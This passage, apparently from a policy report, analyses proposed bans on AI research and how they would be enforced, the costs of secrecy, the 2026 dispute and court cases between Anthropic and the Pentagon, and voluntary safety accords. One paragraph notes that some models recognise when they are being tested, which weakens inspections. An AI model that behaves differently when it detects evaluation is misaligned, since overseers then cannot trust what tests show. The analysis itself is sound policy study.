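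Some of Scher's mechanisms resemble the old voluntary review of cryptography papers, but would be compulsory. Organisations able to do forbidden research would send their results to inspectors before publishing, and software might do the first screening. In the United States, such a rule would need the safeguards that courts expect of a licensing system. The review would mostly catch honest mistakes, because someone breaking the ban on purpose wouldn't submit a paper. Officials would also help researchers avoid such mistakes by explaining what the ban covers, what the penalties are and how to report a violation. Scher considers this education cheap and useful, but it doesn't verify compliance by itself.

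Whistleblowers are more promising against secret projects, and Scher thinks they and intelligence gathering are probably the most effective tools. He suggests offering anonymous reporting channels, payments, and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. He models the payments on a US financial regulator's programme that gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010.

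Inspectors could also test models for unexplained gains. If an agreement froze both computing power and methods, a sudden improvement in a model would suggest that somebody had broken the agreement. But scientists can't reliably predict how good a model should be from what went into it, so a surprising score would justify an investigation without proving a violation. Inspectors also can't test a model they don't know about, and some models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them.

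Scher regards secret data centres as the hardest problem, because many useful experiments need only a handful of chips. The problem will get worse once AI systems can do the research themselves, because a violator will then need chips but hardly any human experts, leaving few potential whistleblowers. Scher also warns that governments could misuse these tools for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

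Scher still guesses that criminal penalties would cut frontier research effort to between 1% and 10% of its former level. If the discovery rate fell by the same proportion, the four-month wait in the first row of the model would become about three to 33 years. He calls this guess speculative. The people who continued the research might include a well-funded state's best researchers, in which case the discovery rate would fall by less than the effort.

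### The proposed international research ban

Scher's paper builds on a draft agreement published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) aims to prevent anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task until it can be done safely, which might take decades. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues think that superintelligence built with anything like present methods could kill everyone, and that even a 10% chance of this would justify stopping.

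The agreement would prohibit training runs of more than 10^24 calculations, which is less than DeepSeek used for R1. Runs above 10^22 would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility.

Article VIII would restrict research on training methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper, methods for training outside monitored sites, and better AI chips. An international body would decide which of this research could continue under supervision and which must stop. Countries could not fund, teach or publish the prohibited research. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would stay legal. Under Article IX, each country would set up an agency to penalise violations and take reports from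 people who find a forbidden result by accident. Inspectors could interview researchers, track their job changes and work inside high-risk organisations.

The proposal acknowledges that banning research is normally a bad idea. It includes a ban because the computing needed for a given AI ability falls about threefold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 calculations to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without approval. Governments would eventually have to monitor home computers, which the proposal describes as wrong and probably infeasible. Progress can also come in jumps. The proposal cites an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computing required by a factor of 7.2, roughly two years' progress. A wholly different approach to AI might need far fewer chips from the start.

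This argument is strong on the direction of the effect, but the speed is uncertain. The threefold figure comes from years in which labs could test ideas on ever larger clusters. Scher notes that researchers need large clusters to tell which ideas work at scale. Limits on computing would therefore slow algorithmic research even without a ban, but they wouldn't stop it, because many innovations come from small experiments.

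How long a restriction delays rivals also depends on which countries it covers. In the draft, Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China stopped as well but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably need a couple of years to catch up. They acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for the full agreement, and propose building up to it in stages.

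### What secrecy costs

Researchers who can't publish have fewer people to correct them. German physicists never caught their mistake about graphite, which helped their enemies, but any group that works in secret can make a similar one. A lab can appoint internal reviewers, but they may share its assumptions, and strict security leaves fewer of them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat compartmentalisation, giving each employee only part of the information, as the central principle for protecting methods. It prevents one careless employee from revealing everything, but also makes people less likely to notice that two parts don't fit together.

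How much a restriction harms safety research depends on what it covers. Toner lists information that governments and the public need, including the results of safety tests, the goals that developers train models to pursue, and how far labs use AI to automate their own research. She finds that this information overlaps very little with the secrets that competitors want. A rule covering only training methods might therefore do little harm, and Redwood Research doubts that hidden changes in model design matter much for safety. A broad rule on "advanced AI research" would be far more harmful, because it would also restrict methods for breaking a model's safeguards, which are dangerous but which people need to see in order to repair those safeguards.

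Secrecy can hurt defenders in much the same way. The Firefox attacks worked because users hadn't yet received the fixes, so there was a good case for keeping the fixes secret until they shipped. But if an attacker already has the information, secrecy only keeps it from defenders.

Tight security can also drive away foreign researchers. According to Epoch AI, most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, which gives American labs talent that rivals want. RAND's two highest security levels involve government-style vetting and limits on travel and communication. Many foreign researchers would fail such vetting or refuse it, and some would take what they know to a competitor. No one knows how many would leave, but a government could lose more from their departure than it gained by stopping a paper.

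Secrecy also concentrates power. A lab that keeps its best models to itself can use them to speed up its own research, which may widen its lead over everyone else. Scher and colleagues fear that on the present course, between one and ten people could control a superintelligence. They think their proposed agreement would reduce that danger, though they admit that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers. A national secrecy rule offers less protection because it lets a few labs and officials keep using research results that no one else is allowed to see.

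### When restriction buys useful time

Restriction is most likely to delay rivals when few groups outside its reach could make the same discovery and the result is hard to infer from a product or an announcement. Even then, the delay is only worth having if someone uses it to work on reducing the danger and could finish in time.

The cryptography findings of 2026 meet these conditions fairly well. Few organisations have comparable models, and the methods aren't part of any product, although other labs learned from the announcement that there was something to find. But if rivals are just four to eight months behind, only the fastest organisations could replace their encryption in time.

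A cheaper training method is a poor candidate for restriction. Staff can take it to a competitor, rivals can learn from products that it works, and a rival with enough chips may not need it. Delaying rivals also has no obvious use unless the government wants the lead for its own sake or needs time to finish a particular safeguard. Expensive methods that only work at the largest scale are better candidates because fewer groups can test them, but foreign labs with large clusters could still catch up.

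Restricting publication of a safety test or a defence usually makes little sense, because publishing it helps more people protect themselves. The main exception is a test that reveals a way to attack systems still in use, where a short delay gives defenders time to act. Officials can keep the delay short by setting a publication date at the start and requiring anyone who wants an extension to show what the extra time would achieve.

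## What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms

Governments may also want to decide how they themselves can use a lab's models. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for every lawful purpose. The Trump administration responded by trying to end all federal use of Anthropic's products and to stop every military contractor from dealing with the company. By November the courts had blocked the broadest of these measures, but the Pentagon could still bar Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it.

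### How the contract talks failed

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a 27 August ruling by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the history, most of which neither side disputes. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. By early 2026 it was the only company whose AI ran on the Pentagon's classified systems, according to Metz's *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI*. Its AI had reached those systems through Palantir, a data analytics company already approved for classified work.

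The military used a version of Claude called Claude Gov, which had looser rules than the public version. The military could use it to analyse foreign intelligence and to hack adversaries, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision. These two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see what the military asked Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

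In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and make Claude available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Amodei, exchanged draft wording for three months with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth required similar "any lawful use" language in the department's AI contracts, so any concession to Anthropic would have broken a general rule.

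The talks worsened in February. Metz recounts a *Wall Street Journal* report that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about Claude's role in the operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president. The court record describes a milder exchange, in which an unnamed Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in an operation while talking to a software vendor. Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to it.

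Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. On 26 February Amodei publicly replied that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

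At 3:47 p.m. on the Friday, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. He also threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help with the transition. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The Treasury, the State Department and other agencies began ending their use of Claude within days. Anthropic received formal notice on 4 March. The same day, Michael wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about a revised contract.

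### Who should decide what the military does with a model

The Pentagon's case rests on democratic control. Voters can replace a president, and Congress can change the law or withhold money, but neither can easily remove the head of a private company. If one supplier may forbid two uses of its product, another could later forbid the use of its products in a particular war. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that military authority belongs to the Commander-in-Chief and the department, "not a tech company" (quoted by MeriTalk).

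A further practical objection to Anthropic's red lines is that an officer under attack can't wait for a company to answer the phone. Michael stated in court papers that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon in December that it would have to call the company in real time to request an exception. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for a think tank aligned with Trump, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objects to a mission-critical supplier keeping control over lawful military uses, because commanders then can't be sure what the product will do.

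Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human supervision, and that his proposals came from studying how the model fails. He said Anthropic had never objected to particular military operations. On surveillance, he argued that existing law did not anticipate AI. An agency might lawfully hold many separate records about Americans, too many for its staff to read together, but a model could combine them into a profile of almost anyone.

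"All lawful uses" is a weak limit where no law applies. No American statute generally bans autonomous weapons. Pentagon policy requires human judgment over the use of force, but the Pentagon can rewrite its own policy. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in autonomous weapons or in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal (Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*). If so, the two exceptions would barely have restricted the Pentagon in practice, and its real objection was to letting a supplier write them.

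The democratic argument is a good reason for the Pentagon to reject Anthropic's terms and buy from someone else, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. The argument is a much weaker reason to punish the company afterwards. It would be stronger if nobody else could supply the product, because by refusing, Anthropic would then be deciding military policy in practice. The Pentagon was partly in that position in February, since no rival product was yet running on its classified systems.

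### What the Defense Production Act could compel

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. It lets the president require a company to accept orders needed for national defence and fill them before its other orders. Wilfully disobeying this requirement is a crime. In 2020 Trump used the Act to make General Motors produce ventilators. The Act does not let the government seize a company, and its original power to requisition property lapsed in 1953.

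Hegseth could most plausibly have used the Act to stop Anthropic from withdrawing the Claude Gov models it already supplied. It is less clear whether he could have used it to remove the two exceptions from the contract. Removing them would have taken no engineering, but the regulations let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer won't meet its regularly established terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms, and the government could have replied that the rule covers only ordinary commercial terms, such as price and delivery.

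An order to train a new version of Claude that refuses nothing would have been harder to defend. A supplier may reject an order for something it doesn't supply, and Anthropic could have claimed a First Amendment right to decide what its model outputs. No court has ruled on either point, because the government never carried out the threat.

Judge Lin thought the threat undermined the government's case, since the Act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security while the designation treated it as a danger. The two positions can be consistent, because a supplier can be both essential and unreliable, and its unreliability matters more when the military depends on it more. But a department that really feared sabotage by Anthropic is unlikely to have wanted to force the company to keep supplying it.

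### Two designations under two laws

Hegseth used two statutes, so the litigation has two tracks. Congress wrote the older one, Section 3252 of Title 10, because it worried about hostile code and counterfeit parts in military computer systems. The newer one, Section 4713 of Title 41, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* that a company excluded under that Act can go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days. Anthropic challenged both designations on 9 March.

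| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What conduct counts | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion of a national security system | Sabotage, malicious functions, taking data or otherwise manipulating information technology |
| Which court heard the case | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
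| Result | Judge Lin struck the designation down on 27 August | A panel upheld it 2–1 on 25 September |
| In force in November 2026 | No | Yes |

Neither designation was as broad as Hegseth's announcement. The government conceded in court that no statute allowed him to ban all commercial activity between military contractors and Anthropic. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that the Justice Department also conceded that, under Section 3252, contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, and could even use it under a general licence to write software for a military system.

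The Section 4713 order covers the Pentagon's purchases and the work contractors do for the Pentagon. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the Pentagon's chief information officer told the department to remove all Anthropic products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work. A company may therefore have to keep Claude out of its work on a missile contract while its other divisions use it freely.

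### The rulings from March to November

Anthropic initially won in court. On 26 March Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction that suspended the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and the Section 3252 designation. SiliconANGLE's *Appeals court rejects Anthropic’s bid to block Pentagon blacklisting* (2026) quotes her rejecting the "Orwellian notion" that the statute lets officials brand an American company a potential adversary in this way. The injunction left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. The government appealed, but both sides agreed to pause the appeal while they waited for the D.C. Circuit to rule.

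On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Section 4713 designation. The United States was at war with Iran, and the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the risk of a court managing how the military obtains AI during a conflict (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). They agreed to hear the case quickly. At the hearing on 19 May, two of the three judges questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). The Pentagon reaffirmed its decision on 3 June, so Anthropic filed a second petition (Foretek, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*, 2026), and the court combined the two.

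Judge Lin issued her final judgment on 27 August. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo that Michael wrote on 2 March, after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. Michael argued that the risk posed by Anthropic had grown partly because the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin treated this as direct evidence that officials had punished Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. She also found that the government had violated due process by acting before Anthropic could respond.

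Lin ruled that Section 3252 deals with covert sabotage, which is very different from openly insisting on contract terms. The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. It never explained why milder measures wouldn't work, and the risk assessment came from Michael, who was then negotiating with Anthropic, instead of from the under secretary for intelligence. Lin saw Michael's friendly email of 4 March as further evidence that the stated reasons were a pretext. The government won only some smaller points. Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had violated the separation of powers, and she cleared several agencies that had either played no part or taken only interim steps.

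Four weeks later the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude within the meaning of Section 4713 when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. They read the statute as not requiring a bad motive. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes their concern that a "critical defense system" using Claude might "fail to engage" when needed. They held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI policy. They also thought prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision afterwards satisfied due process.

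Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that Congress wanted to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage and did not mean to cover an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat.

The two courts also disagreed about the facts. Lin found that Anthropic cannot reach, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government had stopped claiming otherwise. The D.C. Circuit thought it was enough that Anthropic trains the model and could supply altered versions later, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The court also cited times when Claude had refused government requests. Lin's record contains one such case,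 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude. Anthropic fixed the problem, and nothing suggests that the agency was unhappy with the result.

On the evidence Lin describes, the fear of a shutdown in mid-battle was baseless. The concern about future versions is more reasonable, although the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model and the Pentagon decides whether to install it. The larger problem with the D.C. Circuit's reading is that every major lab trains its models to refuse some requests. If that training counts as manipulation, the statute could cover almost any AI supplier. The main protection for the others would be the requirement that a secretary also find that an exclusion is necessary and that milder measures are inadequate.

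On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic argues in its petition that the panel turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". A think tank aligned with Trump opposed the request in November, citing Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of frontier AI against it (Foretek (2026), in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). The government filed its opposition on 18 November (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the full court had not yet decided whether to rehear the case. Lin's permanent injunction applies to the other measures, and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad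 Interpretation* advises contractors to treat the Section 4713 order as binding.

### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

Altman began his own talks with the Pentagon the day after Hegseth met Amodei. He told officials that they should not designate Anthropic, and that OpenAI also opposed using its technology for mass surveillance of Americans or with autonomous weapons. He announced an agreement hours after Anthropic's deadline passed.

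OpenAI accepted the term Anthropic had refused, which allowed the Pentagon to use its models for any lawful purpose. OpenAI said that in return it could install technical guardrails to uphold its principles. Three days later it announced an amendment under which its systems "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". It also said the Pentagon had assured it that defence intelligence agencies, including the NSA, would not use its technology, although a separate agreement could change that.

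Critics of the Pentagon told Metz that it had given OpenAI what it denied Anthropic, which they took as a sign of political motives. The comparison is partly right for surveillance, but the word "intentionally" in OpenAI's contract leaves a gap. The Pentagon could collect Americans' data by accident while watching foreigners and still be allowed to analyse it. On autonomous weapons, OpenAI relied on its guardrails. Amodei, whose company competes with OpenAI, dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff.

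Any such clause is hard to enforce. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, told Metz that a violation may not be obvious, and that OpenAI could at most cancel the service and sue for damages. Anthropic's stricter wording would have had the same weakness, since Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude. Guardrails inside a model can block some requests without anyone having to detect a breach. But under the D.C. Circuit's reading of Section 4713, such guardrails can also make a supplier count as a risk, and OpenAI avoids this mainly because the Pentagon agreed to them.

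### The NSA's use of Mythos

The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, so the order to remove Anthropic's products covered it too. The agency still began using Mythos in the spring, according to news reports that Lin cites. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* reports that NSA specialists got access through Project Glasswing and used the model to attack the government's own networks and find weaknesses before an enemy could.

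In June, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 because of the Commerce Department's export order, though they may have kept earlier versions. The order was meant to keep the model from foreigners, but it interrupted the agency's work, which the designation had not done.

Lin considered the government's interest in Mythos inconsistent with a genuine fear of Anthropic. The government could partly answer this by pointing out that the Pentagon had allowed 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, and that having a model look for flaws under supervision is less risky than building it into a weapon. But an agency that believed its supplier might plant hidden faults would be reckless to let that supplier's model probe its most sensitive networks. The NSA's behaviour suggests that its technical staff trusted Anthropic more than Hegseth did in public.

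### How much money was at stake

Anthropic could easily afford to lose the contract itself. In February 2026 the company put its run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, at $14 billion. The $200 million ceiling is about 1.4% of that. Since the agreement covered two years, its yearly maximum was closer to 0.7%, and the Pentagon was not obliged to spend all of it. (These figures leave out what Anthropic earned through Palantir and other contractors.)

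The threat to the rest of its business was much larger. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers by 50–100%, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even a $2 billion loss would have been about 14% of the February run rate. More than a hundred business customers told the company they were worried about the designation. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a rival's model for its non-defence work with the Food and Drug Administration.

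These are Anthropic's own estimates, and it had a strong incentive to make them large. The government replied that the company's revenue kept growing in the spring. Lin gave this argument little weight because her injunction had already suspended most of the measures. In October Anthropic claimed that the blacklisting had cost it billions in lost business (CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*), but it has not published figures that would let outsiders check the claim.

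Hegseth's ban on commercial activity could have done the most damage. Amazon and Google, which both invest in Anthropic and supply its computing power, are also defence contractors. If they had obeyed the ban literally, they would have had to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon, and Anthropic can't train or run Claude without huge data centres. Rozenshtein called the ban "flatly illegal", and the government later declined to defend it. But between 27 February and the injunction a month later, a cautious contractor could not be sure the ban was illegal.

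The government also has powers that don't depend on buying anything from Anthropic. In June, export controls shut down two of Anthropic's models worldwide, which losing Pentagon business could not have done. A planned share sale gives officials more leverage, because investors pay less for a company in an unresolved fight with its government. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's Tussle With Trump Administration Faces Fresh Legal Setback* reports a target valuation of $2 trillion. If that figure is right, a 1% fall would cost shareholders $20 billion, a hundred times the contract's maximum value.

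### What a lab can refuse with

Courts gave Anthropic its most effective protection. It won an injunction 17 days after suing, and most of its business continued. Judge Lin protected its right to criticise the government and to compete for federal work, but neither she nor the D.C. Circuit gave it a right to sell to the military on its own terms. Her First Amendment ruling also depended on unusually blunt evidence. It would be much harder to win against a future secretary who cited a contract term and said nothing about arrogance or ideology, and the D.C. Circuit has now accepted a designation on that basis.

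Anthropic's other customers mattered almost as much, because a lab that depended on defence contracts could not have afforded to wait for a judge to rule. These customers protect Anthropic less reliably than the 1.4% figure implies, since many of them also work for the government. A lab selling mainly to consumers or foreign companies would be harder to hurt through procurement but more exposed to export controls.

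When researchers are scarce, a lab that gives in risks losing those who object, because they can leave for a competitor. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities two weeks after OpenAI had signed with the Pentagon, and OpenAI's agreement stood. The Pentagon needed only one capable company to agree, so these employees' objections could protect Anthropic only if they also changed their own employers' decisions.

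Rival labs failed to stand together for the same reason. Altman opposed the designation and claimed to share both of Anthropic's limits, but OpenAI took the business. If OpenAI, Google and xAI had all insisted on the same exceptions, Hegseth would have had to accept them or do without frontier models. A joint position would be hard to maintain, since each lab could gain by abandoning it, and an explicit agreement on terms of sale might violate antitrust law. Technology trade associations did back Anthropic in court, which cost their members far less than turning down a contract would have.

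A corporate charter protects a lab mainly from its own shareholders. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance investors' returns against a stated public purpose. Its directors can therefore give up revenue on principle with less fear of a shareholder lawsuit. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, can choose a majority of the board. Anthropic told the court that dropping the limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded".

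None of this binds a government, and no judge relied on the charter. The charter doesn't determine what directors will choose either. OpenAI's business is also a public benefit corporation, and its leaders made the opposite choice. The charter may have made refusal easier for Anthropic's board, but Amodei's own views and the company's income from other sources probably mattered more.

The Pentagon's dependence on Claude also gave Anthropic bargaining power, at least for a while. The Pentagon wanted up to six more months of service, and two people told Metz that the military was using Claude in the war with Iran. Such bargaining power runs out once a competitor gains access to classified systems. The dependence didn't make Anthropic safer, because it also gave officials a reason to threaten to compel the company under the Defense Production Act.

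### Michael's threat of export controls

In October 2026 Michael, by then also a member of Trump's "super intelligence" task force, extended the threat to the whole industry. He vowed in an interview to use executive powers, including export controls, against AI companies that don't cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*.

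The threat is credible because the Commerce Department had done this to Anthropic four months earlier. An export order could also reach labs that avoid the designation's procurement sanctions by never selling to the Pentagon, since every frontier lab has foreign customers and staff. To fight an export order, a lab would probably need a constitutional claim like the one Anthropic won in California.

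Michael does not run export controls, so Commerce would have to agree. If Commerce sent a letter to a company that had just criticised the administration, the company's lawyers would quote his interview as evidence of retaliation, as Anthropic's lawyers did with the posts by Trump and Hegseth. The company's case would be weaker if it had only refused to delay a release or share a model, because officials could then claim to be regulating a dangerous product. A lab considering a refusal would also have to survive until a judge ruled.

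## Voluntary accords, state shareholdings and nationalization

The month before Michael threatened AI companies with export controls, six of them promised the White House that they would police themselves. For much of 2026, American officials and politicians also discussed how closely to supervise the labs and whether the public should own part of them.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked* lists the leaders as Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, who founded xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which own much of the computing power that labs rent, did not sign.

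The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's four commitments at length. Each company is to monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, in areas such as hacking and biological and chemical threats, and to make sure the models don't break into computer systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor makes its own assessment. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

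Large companies check their financial accounts in much the same way, with internal controls, an outside auditor and an audit committee. But accounting law specifies what the auditor must check and penalizes executives who sign false reports. The accord has no equivalent rules or penalties. Luiza Jarovsky, an AI governance specialist whom Nautilus cites, points out that it doesn't define "alignment" or "robust internal controls".

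Trump called the accord "morally binding", and nobody claims that it is legally binding. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, the accord is criticized by a former official of CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks. CFIUS must be able to verify and enforce the agreements it negotiates. The official notes that the signatories say they "believe" each company "should" adopt the controls, and that they use "will" only when promising to meet regularly about standards. The accord's closing lines are a little firmer. In them, the companies describe themselves as committed to the controls, but they set no date.

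Fifteen companies had made similar voluntary safety commitments to President Biden in 2023, and Apple joined them a year later, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). Trump's accord is shorter and less detailed, but his administration soon created a body to follow up on it.

### The Super Intelligence Force and the December deadlines

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Michael, Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chair Andrew Ferguson, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

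On 15 October the group adopted a charter that gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. It also agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and control of models. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, adds that the meeting discussed no new laws or rules. But the group's leaders warned companies that "delayed notification" of incidents "will not be tolerated". Michael is to build the system for labs to report break-ins, jailbreaks and other problems, while Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, oversee work on the accord.

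The Justice Department set up its own task force in a memo of 13 October and announced it on 5 November. National Law Review (2026) lists its six functions:

- organising criminal and civil enforcement involving AI
- preventing clashes between investigations
- recommending enforcement priorities
- acting as the department's main contact with the Super Intelligence Force
- absorbing an earlier AI task force and coordinating the department's civil lawsuits
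- writing guidance on prosecutions and corporate compliance, and advising on legislation

Other parts of the department should, when asked, notify the task force before they open an AI investigation, bring charges or settle a case. The memo doesn't appear to require the task force's approval. But the political appointees who lead it would learn of a case against a lab before the case became public, and the lab's lawyers could lobby them in Washington. National Law Review expects the extra step to slow investigations. Officials could therefore use the arrangement to protect a lab they like as easily as to threaten one they dislike.

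The six companies agreed on dates for the accord when they met administration officials on 3 December, with SpaceX attending for xAI. According to CNA (2026), the companies agreed to form an internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for internal controls by 31 December. They committed to having minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim to" have a board committee review compliance by the same date.

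### What makes a voluntary promise costly to break

Outsiders can penalise a company for breaking a promise only if they can tell that it has. It is hard to show that a lab's controls aren't "robust", but anyone can ask on 1 January whether the lab has hired an auditor, and a refusal to answer would suggest that it hasn't. The December deadlines therefore did more than the signing ceremony to deter companies from ignoring the accord, though a company could still meet them by hiring a weak auditor.

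A voluntary promise can also have legal consequences once a company advertises it. The FTC can sue a company for deceiving customers, including by claiming to follow a code of conduct that it ignores. Investors can sue over false statements in the documents for a share sale, and both OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to list their shares. A lab that told investors it complied with the accord might have to defend that claim in court. Neither kind of lawsuit can force a lab to claim compliance, and the vaguer the promise, the harder it is to prove that the lab lied.

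An administration can punish a lab by sending an export letter or cancelling a contract, so it doesn't need the accord to be enforceable. Clayton has already cited the accord while discussing the labs' cryptography findings. A company that has displeased the administration therefore risks punishment if it breaks its promise. The accord does much less to restrain a company that officials favour, because no one else can enforce it.

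### How a state gains control without buying a company

Supervision gives a government control when the supervisor answers to officials who can act on what they learn. Under the accord, auditors report to the company's own board, so the state gains little control directly. The reporting system Michael is building could change this. If labs have to tell officials about every serious incident within days, officials will know when to demand a delay, and the labs will find it harder to dispute the facts.

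A firm that does classified work needs a security clearance for itself and for its most senior manager, so an agency can make it very hard for a particular person to run the firm by denying that person a clearance. The Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that nobody has a right to a clearance, and judges rarely question a refusal. If foreigners control the firm, the government can also require government-approved outside directors. Frontier labs can avoid these controls by declining classified work, but that would become harder if the best computing sites or the most valuable research required clearance.

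The state can also supply resources that labs need, such as land for data centres. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its own sites for private AI data centres, among them Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which enriched uranium for the Manhattan Project. As landlord, the department could write conditions on security, inspection and use into the leases. That November, Trump ordered the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI and government data. E&E News' *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump's science directives* reports that representatives of 24 companies attended the mission's first official meeting, which ended with companies signing memorandums of understanding.

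For now this dependence is weak, because labs get most of their computing power from private cloud companies, but local opposition to data centres may strengthen it. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) reports that voters passed more than 30 measures restricting data centres in November 2026. A lab blocked by such measures has more reason to build on federal land and accept the government's conditions.

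### The Intel stake and the offers of shares in AI labs

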